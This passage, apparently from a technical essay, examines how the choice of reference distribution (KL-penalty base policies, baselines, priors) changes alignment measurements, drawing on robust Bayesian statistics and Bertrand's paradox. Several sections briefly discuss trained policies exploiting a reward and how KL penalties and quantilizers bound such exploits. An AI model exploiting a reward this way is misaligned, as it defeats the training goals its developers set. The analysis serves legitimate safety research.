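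3. Recompute the result under each one. If the reference only measures a finished system, this takes a new calculation. If it shaped the training, it takes a new training run.
4. Record whether the size, the ranking or the sign of the result changes.

Changing the reference can change the size of a result and sometimes its direction. The tidying robot's score ranged from 1 to 66 bits across four defaults, so its size means little without the default, but a more reliable robot would score higher under all four. In one of the DPO experiments, the effect of training changed sign: training improved tulu-2-7b when the model itself was the reference and made it worse when mistral-v0.2 was.

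### Two rules for changing the reference

The first rule gives the exact effect of replacing a reference Q₁ by another, Q₂. For any outcome, log(P/Q₂) = log(P/Q₁) + log(Q₁/Q₂). Averaging both sides under P gives

KL(P ‖ Q₂) = KL(P ‖ Q₁) + Σ P(x) · log( Q₁(x)/Q₂(x) )

P appears in the last term only as a weight, so researchers with a sample of a model's replies can estimate the change by scoring those replies with both references, even if they can't see the model's probabilities.

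The references also need to assign similar probabilities to the outcomes that are likely under P, which may be unlikely under both references. Suppose two references are nearly identical, except that an exploit has probability 10⁻⁶ under Q₁ and 10⁻¹² under Q₂. If a policy uses the exploit one time in a million, its divergences from Q₁ and Q₂ differ by about 0.00002 bits. If it uses the exploit half the time, they differ by about 10 bits. Comparing the references only on ordinary text can miss this difference.

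The second rule gives a limit that holds for every P. Suppose neither reference makes any outcome more than C times as probable as the other does. Then the logarithm of Q₁/Q₂ always lies between −log C and log C. Its average under P does too, so switching references changes the KL divergence from the reference by at most log C. Adding up outcomes shows that no event's probability changes by more than a factor of C, so Yudkowsky's score also changes by at most log C. If C is 2, neither measure can change by more than one bit.

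One system's score can rise by log C while another's falls by log C, so their ranking cannot change if the gap between the scores is greater than 2 log C. Probabilities from reweighting the reference, such as those of the optimal policy under a KL penalty, can change by a factor of up to C², because the normalising constant can also change.

C has to cover whole outcomes, because small differences between tokens' probabilities compound. If two language models' probabilities for each token never differ by more than 1%, their probabilities for a 1,000-token text can still differ by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 21,000, or 14 bits.

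### A ranking that reverses

Suppose policy A chooses among three actions with probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and policy B with probabilities (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The table gives their KL divergences from three possible references.

| Reference | Policy A | Policy B | Which has moved less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.13 bits | 1.24 bits | A |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.50 bits | 0.50 bits | Neither |
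| (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 1.24 bits | 0.13 bits | B |

By the first rule, moving from the top row to the bottom row adds 0.8 · log₂ 3 − 0.1 · log₂ 3 = 1.11 bits to A's score and subtracts 1.11 bits from B's. The second rule could not have ruled out the reversal, because with C = 3 it guarantees the order of the scores only when the gap exceeds 3.17 bits, and the gap here was 1.11 bits.

The ranking of A and B reverses at the middle row. A and B are equally random and treat the third action alike, so their ranking depends only on which of the first two actions the reference makes more probable. People can settle that without agreeing on the exact reference. Finding where a ranking reverses and asking whether anyone could defend a reference beyond that point is often easier than arguing about which reference is correct.

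### What Bayesian statistics offers

Statisticians have long had the same problem with priors. In *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, Berger defines the field as the study of "the sensitivity of Bayesian answers to uncertain inputs". Kadane and Srinivasan trace early work on sensitivity to the prior to a 1963 paper by Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage.

*Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) divides the methods into local and global ones. Local methods calculate how fast the answer changes as the prior begins to change. Global methods take a whole class of priors around the original and find the lowest and highest answers in it. Local methods need less computation but must extrapolate. In the example above, extrapolating in a straight line from the first reference predicts the tie 41% of the way to the third reference, but it occurs at 50%.

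A global analysis requires choosing a class of priors. DeRoberts and Hartigan (1981), in *Bayesian Inference Using Intervals of Measures*, use all priors that lie between a lower and an upper measure, which resembles the limit C. They show that Bayes' rule turns such an interval into another of the same kind. As data accumulate, the range of answers approaches the posterior mean plus or minus a fixed number of posterior standard deviations, so under their conditions the choice of prior matters less with more data.

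Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, study a different class:

π = (1 − ε) · π₀ + ε · q

Here π₀ is the original prior, ε is the amount of error considered possible in it, and q is a "contamination", which can be any distribution or can be restricted to distributions of a certain shape.

The restrictions on q can matter more than ε. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) describes a bag of 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it ten times and gets ten heads. The probability that the drawn coin is the unfair one is 1/(1 + 101/1,024), or 91%.

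Now let ε be 0.05. If q can only move weight between the two kinds of coin, the answer ranges from 91% to 98%. But if q can introduce a new explanation, such as a trick that makes a fair coin land heads ten times, the answer can fall to 15%. Ten heads had a probability of only 1.1% under the original prior, so an explanation that predicts them outweighs all the others combined, even with only 5% of the weight.

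Contamination can also lower a KL divergence far more than it can raise it. Mixing 5% of another distribution into the reference lowers each probability by at most 5%, so it can raise the divergence by no more than 0.07 bits. But if the other distribution is P itself, the new reference gives every outcome at least a twentieth of the probability that P gives it, so the divergence is at most 4.3 bits, even if it was infinite before.

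### Where these methods fail

If one reference gives zero probability to something to which the other gives positive probability, no finite C exists and the second rule gives no guarantee. The range of possible answers may then be too wide to be informative.

Owhadi and colleagues prove that, for continuous quantities, two models can be arbitrarily close in total variation distance and still lead to opposite conclusions from the same data, however much data there is. In their example, a parameter with a uniform prior determines whether a distribution between 0 and 1 leans towards 0 or towards 1. A second model differs only in making values in a tiny interval around 0.5 a billion times less likely unless the parameter is at least 0.999. Both models predict a mean of about 0.5 before any data is seen. After a single observation very close to 0.5, the first model still gives 0.5, but the second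 gives nearly 1, because in that model only parameters of at least 0.999 explain the observation well.

One could object that nobody would choose the second model without first seeing the data. Owhadi and colleagues reply that the worst prior in a class always depends on the data, so the objection would rule out all sensitivity analysis of this kind. They accept that a worst-case range is not the only measure of robustness. The objection has some force for someone choosing a reference, and it is a good reason to list the alternatives before seeing the results.

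*On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) proves that posteriors are stable under small changes and argues that this does not contradict the brittleness results. The coin example suggests how both can be true. For given data, ε has little effect on the posterior if it is small compared with the probability that the prior gave to those data, but that probability shrinks as the amount of data grows.

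Limiting the ratios helps only if the limit applies to the dataset as a whole. In another of Owhadi and colleagues' examples, the highest estimate from any prior in the class is 0.5 before any data are seen. If each data point's probability can be wrong by a factor of up to 1.1, the highest estimate rises to 0.87 after ten points and to more than 0.999 after 50.

Rare events are a problem even when the supports match, because data about ordinary events provide little information about them. Owhadi and colleagues compare the probability of landing at least six standard deviations from the mean under a normal distribution with the highest probability possible under any distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. The second is about 14 million times the first, a difference of 24 bits. They acknowledge that a modest sample would reveal that extreme distribution, but a distribution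 with a normal-looking middle and somewhat heavier tails could go unnoticed.

### When the reference is a language model

An easy test to run before trying other base policies is to set β to zero, which removes the penalty for moving away from the reference. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) did this for machine translation, comparing β at 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05. The best scores differed by only 0.19 points for Basque and 0.61 for Chinese, while training had added about 3.5 and 5 points. If removing the penalty changes so little, replacing its reference with a similar model probably won't change much either. However, the original model still matters as the starting point. This training also adjusted only a small set of added parameters, which limits how far a model can move even without the penalty.

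If the penalty does matter, the next step is to measure how much the candidate references differ. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimates the divergence between two models from how much the difference in their log probabilities varies over 10,000 texts.

| Models compared | Typical divergence, bits per byte |
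|---|---|
| Same small model trained from different random starts | 0.1 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Before and after rounding the parameters to 8 bits | 0.44 |
| Before and after rounding them to 4 bits | 0.49 |
| Two models of the same type | 0.95 |
| Two models of any type | 2.2 |

The texts averaged 972 bytes, so even 0.40 bits per byte is nearly 400 bits per text. Rounding the parameters, which developers do to save memory, changed the models about as much as fine-tuning did, so a rounded copy of the base policy is a different reference. Kishino and colleagues did not test other kinds of text, and none of their texts came from a policy trained to exploit a reward, so these figures are only a rough guide to the effect of swapping references.

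The main test is to retrain with a different reference while keeping β, the starting model, the data and the evaluation fixed, and then to retune β for each reference. The first comparison isolates the effect of changing the reference, and the second shows what a developer who tunes β for each reference would gain or lose. When Liu and colleagues gave mistral-7b the stronger mistral-v0.2 as its reference, its score rose by 5.6 points with β at 0.1 but by only 0.9 with β at 0.01. With the best β for each reference, the gain was 4.0 points.

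A candidate reference doesn't always have to divide text into the same tokens as the model being trained. DPO uses only the probability of a whole reply, so Liu and colleagues could train tulu-2-7b with llama3 as its reference although the two use different tokens. A penalty calculated token by token requires both models to use the same tokens.

Estimating the divergence adds its own error. There are infinitely many possible replies, so researchers sample some and average the log ratio. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that this average is correct in expectation but noisy, and can even be negative. With policy A and the first reference above, one sample in five gives −1 bit, although the true divergence is 0.13 bits. A popular correction by John Schulman prevents negative estimates, but its variance can be unbounded.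 Amini and colleagues instead calculate the exact divergence over all possible next tokens at each step of a sampled reply, which never gives a higher variance than the simple average.

These tests can't measure the probability of a rare behaviour, because a sample of n replies can't distinguish between probabilities far below 1/n, as *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out. But a language model gives the exact probability of any particular text, so researchers can collect exploits from the trained policy and compare how likely each one is under each reference. The results give only a lower limit on the probability of the whole behaviour, since the same exploit can take many forms.

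Estimating the total takes special methods. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) divides a rare event into stages and multiplies their conditional probabilities, so eight stages with probability 1/10 each give 10⁻⁸. It also warns that treating a network's internal activations as independent tends to overestimate rare events. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from the ten queries most likely to produce the behaviour, so the forecast is sensitive to which queries are in the test set. These estimates should come with a range, and the ranking of two references on rare behaviour should hold across it.

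### What to report about a reference

Cha and Cho observe that most research on training from preferences studies how to regularise a model and takes the reference model as given. Readers can check the choice of reference only if a paper includes the following.

- The exact reference and its purpose. For a language model, this means the version, the numerical precision, the prompt format and the sampling settings, since some settings give unlikely tokens zero probability. For other references, it means the baseline and the null action, the goals and their weights, the universal machine, or the default distribution.
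- The direction of the divergence, its unit, and whether it is a total or an average per token.
- The estimator, the number of samples, and which policy and prompts produced them.
- β, the scale of the reward, and whether the researchers tuned β separately for each reference.
- Any outcomes to which the reference gives zero probability, and the smallest probability that the data can support.
- The alternatives tried, with the lowest and highest results, and whether the size, ranking or sign changed.
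- The tipping point, if there is one, described in terms of what someone would have to believe to reach the opposite conclusion.

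## Whether any reference can be justified on principle

A sensitivity test shows how much the choice of reference matters, but not which choice is right. Philosophers and statisticians have proposed several principles for choosing a probability distribution without relying on personal opinion. Most of these were meant for priors, so they apply most directly to references that represent ignorance.

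### Indifference

The principle of indifference, as John Maynard Keynes stated it in 1921, gives alternatives equal probability if there is no known reason to favour one. The best argument for it is its record of success. The physicist Edwin Jaynes points out in *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973) that card players risk money on it, and that James Clerk Maxwell used it to correctly predict how the viscosity of a gas depends on its density.

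The difficulty is deciding what the alternatives are. Schwarz's *Simplicity and indifference* discusses Bas van Fraassen's example of a factory that makes cubes with sides between 0 and 2 cm. If all side lengths are equally likely, the next cube has a side below 1 cm with probability 1/2. But the volumes range from 0 to 8 cm³, and a side below 1 cm means a volume below 1 cm³, so if all volumes are equally likely, the probability is 1/8. More generally, spreading the probability evenly over the k-th power of the side gives (1/2)ᵏ, which can be any number between 0 and 1, depending on k. A machine that always keeps the side below 1 cm would therefore score 1 bit of optimisation if the reference distribution is uniform over side length, but 3 bits if it is uniform over volume.

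In 1888 the mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a similar problem. He asked how likely it is that a randomly drawn chord, a straight line between two points on a circle, is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

| What is chosen evenly | Which chords are long enough | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The chord's angle at a fixed end point | Those in the middle 60° of 180° | 1/3 |
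| The chord's distance from the centre | Those within half a radius | 1/2 |
| The chord's midpoint, over the circle's area | Those with midpoints in an inner circle of half the radius | 1/4 |

*The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves that indifference is consistent with any answer from 0 to 1, because here it requires only that rotating the circle leave the distribution unchanged.

A common reply is that "at random" is ambiguous, and that each way of drawing chords has its own correct answer. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel objects that the principle is meant for exactly those cases where we don't know which method was used. We could apply indifference to the methods too. Giving the three methods above equal weight yields 13/36, or about 36%, but a different list of methods would yield a different average. Shackel argues that the paradox therefore returns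 when we choose among methods. A hyperprior over universal machines has a similar problem, since it only moves the choice of machine up a level.

### Invariance

Jaynes thought that indifference should apply to whole problems instead of events. If two problems give us the same information, we should assign the same probabilities in both. Bertrand didn't specify the circle's orientation, size or position, so the answer should not depend on them.

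Let r be the distance from the circle's centre to the chord's midpoint. Because orientation doesn't matter, the density of midpoints per unit area can depend only on r. Because size doesn't matter, it must be proportional to r^(q−2) for some positive number q, and the probability of a long chord is then (1/2)^q. Moving the circle slightly leaves the distribution unchanged only if q = 1, so that probability is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague tossed broom straws at a five-inch circle on the floor, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely matched this distribution.

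Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, shows that the same three symmetries can support the other answers. Suppose we throw darts instead of straws, and each dart marks the midpoint of a chord. Moving the circle doesn't move the dart, so the density of midpoints must be constant. Then q = 2, and the answer is 1/4. Drory also stood a stick upright on the edge of a circle and let it fall. It fell across the circle in 363 of 700 attempts, and 123 of those chords (34%) were long enough, close to the 1/3 that the symmetries predict for this method.

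Each experiment confirmed the calculation for its own procedure. Symmetry can therefore help find the distribution once someone has specified the process that produces the outcomes, but it doesn't determine which process to specify.

Jaynes admitted that the method can't solve some problems. Suppose a mixture of wine and water is at least half wine. The probability that it is at least three-quarters wine is 1/2 if the share of wine is uniformly distributed, but 1/3 if the ratio of water to wine is uniformly distributed. Jaynes suggested that such problems leave so much unspecified that no distribution can satisfy all the symmetries. The same difficulty seems to arise for programs if every computable renaming of their outputs counts as a symmetry, because infinitely many outputs can't all be equally likely.

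Jaynes's *Prior Probabilities* (1968) acknowledges that "complete ignorance" is too vague to determine a prior until someone specifies which changes would leave the problem the same. If adding a constant to a quantity x makes no difference, the prior is uniform. If changing the units of x makes no difference, the prior density is proportional to 1/x, which gives the range from 1 to 10 the same weight as the range from 10 to 100.

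For the cubes, this second prior gives the same answer whether we use side or volume. But its total weight is infinite unless we set a minimum side length, and the answer depends on that minimum. If it is 0.1 cm, the probability that a side is below 1 cm is 77%, and if it is 0.001 cm, the probability is 91%. It's also doubtful that we are ignorant of the scale if we know that no side exceeds 2 cm.

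### Priors derived from an experiment

Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist and statistician, proposed a rule that gives the same prior however one labels the unknown quantity. As *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) explains, it derives the prior from the probabilities that the model gives to possible data:

π(θ) ∝ √i(θ)

where i(θ), the Fisher information, measures how sharply those probabilities change with the unknown θ. Roughly speaking, the prior gives equal weight to steps in θ that the experiment could distinguish equally well.

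The Jeffreys prior depends on the experiment. If an instrument measures the side of a cube, known to be at most 2 cm, with the same random error at every size, the prior is uniform over side, and a side below 1 cm has probability 1/2. If the instrument instead measures volume with a constant error, the prior is uniform over volume and the probability is 1/8.

José Bernardo's "reference priors" generalise this idea. (In statistics, the term has this narrower meaning.) Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009), in *The formal definition of reference priors*, imagine repeating the whole experiment k times and calculate how much one would expect to learn:

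I(π) = E[ KL(posterior ‖ prior) ]

The reference prior maximizes the information that the data are expected to add about the unknown quantity, in the limit of infinitely many repetitions of the experiment. With one unknown quantity and a well-behaved model, it is the same as the Jeffreys prior. With several unknowns, the method treats them in sequence, and the user has to choose the order.

Some problems have no natural prior of this kind. Suppose each measurement has an even chance of coming from a bell curve with an unknown centre or from one centred at zero. All the data may have come from the curve centred at zero, so no amount of data rules out even very distant values for the unknown centre. Berger and colleagues show that neither the uniform prior nor the Jeffreys prior gives a usable posterior in this case.

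In *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"* (2009), the statistician Dennis Lindley, a former student of Jeffreys, raises the more basic objection that ignorance about a probability should not depend on how someone plans to study it. Suppose a tester runs an AI system ten times, and it fails only on the last run. If the tester had planned ten runs, the Jeffreys prior implies a 13.6% chance of failure on the next run. If the tester had planned to continue until the first failure, the chance is 9.5%, although the results are identical.

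| Prior | Chance of failure after one failure in 10 runs | After no failures in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the failure rate | 16.7% | 0.10% |
| Jeffreys, number of runs fixed in advance | 13.6% | 0.05% |
| Jeffreys, runs until the first failure | 9.5% | n/a |
| Jaynes's "complete ignorance" | 10% | Effectively 0 |
| Every sequence of results equally likely | 50% | 50% |

The fourth prior is proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)). Jaynes derived it by imagining a population with conflicting beliefs about θ and requiring that a new piece of evidence leave the overall distribution of beliefs unchanged. After 1,000 successful runs, the posterior puts essentially all its weight on a failure rate of zero, which would be reckless in a safety test. Jaynes intended this prior only for cases where we don't know whether both outcomes are possible, and considered the uniform prior appropriate when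 we know that they are. The post *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates* points out that someone who starts from the last prior never learns from experience, even though that prior also looks neutral.

Defenders of reference priors can answer Lindley by giving the priors a more modest purpose. Berger and colleagues describe them as uninformative for a specified model and intend them to work well when used repeatedly with that model. A 2017 commentary, *Some discussions on the Read Paper "Beyond subjective and objective in statistics"*, likewise says that the aim is to derive priors automatically, not to make every objective analysis reach the same conclusion. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the reference prior a useful convention rather than a description of ignorance.

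### Maximum entropy

Jaynes also recommended choosing the highest-entropy distribution consistent with the known facts. This avoids adding any pattern that the facts don't require. For a finite list of outcomes and no other facts, it gives the uniform distribution, which is justified only if the list is right.

For continuous quantities, the definition itself needs a reference. Replacing the sum in the usual formula by an integral gives a number that changes when we switch from side to volume. Jaynes's corrected formula is

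H = −∫ p(x) · log( p(x)/m(x) ) dx

where m is a base measure. If m is a probability distribution, H is minus the KL divergence of p from m. If all we know is the range of x, maximising H simply returns m, so for the cubes the answer is again 1/2 or 1/8. Jaynes accepted that the conclusions depend on m, and used symmetries to supply it.

If we also know the average of some quantity f(x), the solution is

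p(x) = m(x) · exp(λ · f(x)) / Z

where λ is chosen to produce the known average. This has the same form as the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with the base policy in place of m, the reward in place of f, and 1/β in place of λ. Maximum entropy can therefore justify the way a KL penalty reweights a base policy, but not the base policy itself.

Additional facts can make the base measure less important. Suppose we learn that the cubes' average side is 1 cm. If we started from a uniform distribution over side, the probability of a side below 1 cm is still 50%. If we started from a uniform distribution over volume, it rises from 12.5% to 53%, close to the first answer. But the probability of a side below 0.1 cm is 5% with the first starting distribution and 0.26% with the second. Knowing an average helps little with rare outcomes, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

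### Worst-case reasoning

Another argument for maximum entropy rests on worst-case loss rather than on any idea of ignorance. Suppose a forecaster loses −log p, where p is the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that occurs, and the true distribution could be any member of a set Γ. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* shows that, under suitable conditions, the forecast with the smallest worst-case expected loss is the member of Γ with the highest entropy.

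Someone still has to choose Γ, the set of distributions considered possible. For example, the safest forecast for the probability of a small cube is 1/2 if that probability could be anything from 1/8 to 1/2, but 1/4 if it can't exceed 1/4. For continuous quantities, the loss also depends on whether the forecast is for side length or volume, so someone must still choose a base measure too.

The adversarial argument for quantilizers has the same limitation, because it works for any trusted distribution, including a dangerous one. In general, worst-case reasoning can be used to select a rule once someone has supplied a reference distribution or a set of candidates.

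### What would have happened otherwise

A reference that is a forecast can sometimes be checked against fact. Shackel notes that Bertrand's question may have a definite answer when a physical process produces the chords, such as birds flying over a circular flower bed. A baseline or default distribution is similarly definite once its user specifies what replaces the agent, when the replacement happens, and which other conditions may vary. The user can then estimate it by running repeated trials without the agent.

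The last requirement is easy to overlook. Lindley stresses that a probability always has two arguments, the event and the conditions under which someone is uncertain about it. In the tidying robot example, the default probability of a tidy room is 1/2 only for someone who doesn't know whether the cleaner is coming.

If the reference distribution is meant to inform a decision, a sensible rule is to base it on everything known before the decision and nothing that results from it. Each decision-maker then has a definite reference, but two people with different information will still have different ones. The rule also doesn't specify what replaces the agent.

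Trials show what happens on average without the agent, not what would have happened on a particular occasion. For a system whose effects occur only once, such as a lasting change to a country's economy, no trial is possible, so the default depends on a model. The default may still have a correct value, but nobody can check it directly.

### Evidence of acceptable behaviour

A reference that represents trusted behaviour is justified differently, by a record of acceptable behaviour in circumstances like those in which the system will use it. The reference doesn't have to be neutral. A base policy that always answers in the same cautious style is heavily biased, and that bias may make it a good choice.

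The amount of evidence needed depends on what the system does with the reference. With the uniform or Jeffreys prior in the table above, a thousand successful runs leave a 0.05% to 0.1% chance of failure on the next run. That may be acceptable for a system that only copies the reference, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise it to between 5% and 10%.

The main objection is that a good record covers only the situations tested. The evidence therefore has to cover a wide range of situations, and it has to be about the distribution the system will actually use, not the person it imitates. Testing also can't decide what counts as acceptable, which is a value judgement, though people can state it before the tests begin.

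### Whether to declare the choice or derive it

Jaynes wanted to remove all personal opinion from priors. He held that two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities, and that personal probability "belongs to the field of psychology". Others think this asks too much. *Role and meaning of subjective probability* argues that a subjective prior need not be arbitrary, because it can express what an experienced person knows even if no formula produces it.

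Jaynes's requirement also doesn't settle the choice. It rules out differences between people with the same information, but they could satisfy it by all using a uniform distribution over side length, or by all using one over volume. *Discussion of "Objective Priors"* (2011) observes that statisticians have many criteria for objective priors, some without a unique solution, so the choice "quickly ceases to be purely objective".

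Gelman and Hennig (2015), in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, argue that every part of an analysis involves judgement, including the choice of data and model. Priors aren't necessarily more subjective than these other choices, and researchers can often estimate them from observed frequencies. In alignment, choosing the reward model and the test prompts also involves judgement, so it would be odd to demand perfect neutrality only of the reference distribution.

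Some choices are still worse than others. Berger and colleagues discuss an example by Fraser, Monette and Ng in which the uniform prior is demonstrably bad. The unknown θ is a positive whole number, and the experiment reports one of three numbers with equal probability: half of θ (rounded down), twice θ, or twice θ plus one. If it reports 10, θ must be 5, 20 or 21. With a uniform prior, each has a probability of 1/3, so the larger two have a total probability of 2/3. But θ is one of the larger two only when the experiment reports half of θ, which happens a third of the time whatever θ is. A prior proportional to 1/θ gives the larger two a total probability of 33%, which is about right.

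This example supports a position between the two extremes. Once people agree on the model and a criterion, some references are objectively better than others. The criterion here is that claims made with 2/3 confidence should be right about 2/3 of the time. The choice of model and criterion is still a judgement, and people should declare it.

Lindley is less worried by disagreement, since scientists often disagree when data are scarce and agree as evidence accumulates. This is reassuring for a prior that the system will update on plenty of relevant data, but it helps much less with a fixed reference, such as the base policy in a KL penalty, or with beliefs about actions that an agent never tries.

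### Which principle suits which reference

The purpose of a reference (trust, forecast or ignorance) determines which of these principles can justify it.

| Reference | Purpose | Most useful principle | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | Trust | Evidence of acceptable behaviour | What is acceptable, and which situations to test |
| Baseline | Usually a forecast | Causal counterfactual | What replaces the agent, and from when |
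| Goals, for predicting an agent | Forecast | Frequencies across training runs | Which training runs are realistic |
| Goals, for limiting impact | What people might want | Evidence about what people value | How to weigh different people and interests |
| Prior over programs | Ignorance | None that selects a machine | The language, and how to encode the data |
| Default distribution | Usually a forecast | Causal counterfactual | What replaces the system, and which conditions may vary |

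A default distribution or baseline is the easiest reference to settle when researchers can repeat the situation without the agent. If the baseline also has to be safe, as in a moving car, it needs the same kind of evidence as a base policy, because an accurate forecast isn't enough. Testing can rule out candidate base policies, but several may pass, and developers can then reasonably choose among them by performance.

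Symmetry can't settle a distribution over goals, because the option that most goals favour can differ between two symmetric distributions. If the purpose is to predict an agent, however, the right distribution is a question of fact, although a hard one to answer, because training is a physical process that produces some goals more often than others. It plays the same role as the straws or the falling stick in Bertrand's problem. In an impact measure, the weights also express how much different people's interests should count, which no frequency can determine.

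The prior over programs is the hardest to justify. The search for a natural universal machine failed, and Neth notes in passing that one must first choose how to encode events, because the same events, such as stock market movements, can be recorded as many different strings of bits. One can still require that the prior rule out no hypothesis under consideration, and prefer languages in which the hypotheses known to cause trouble are not unusually short. These criteria exclude some bad priors, but choosing among the rest is a matter of judgement.
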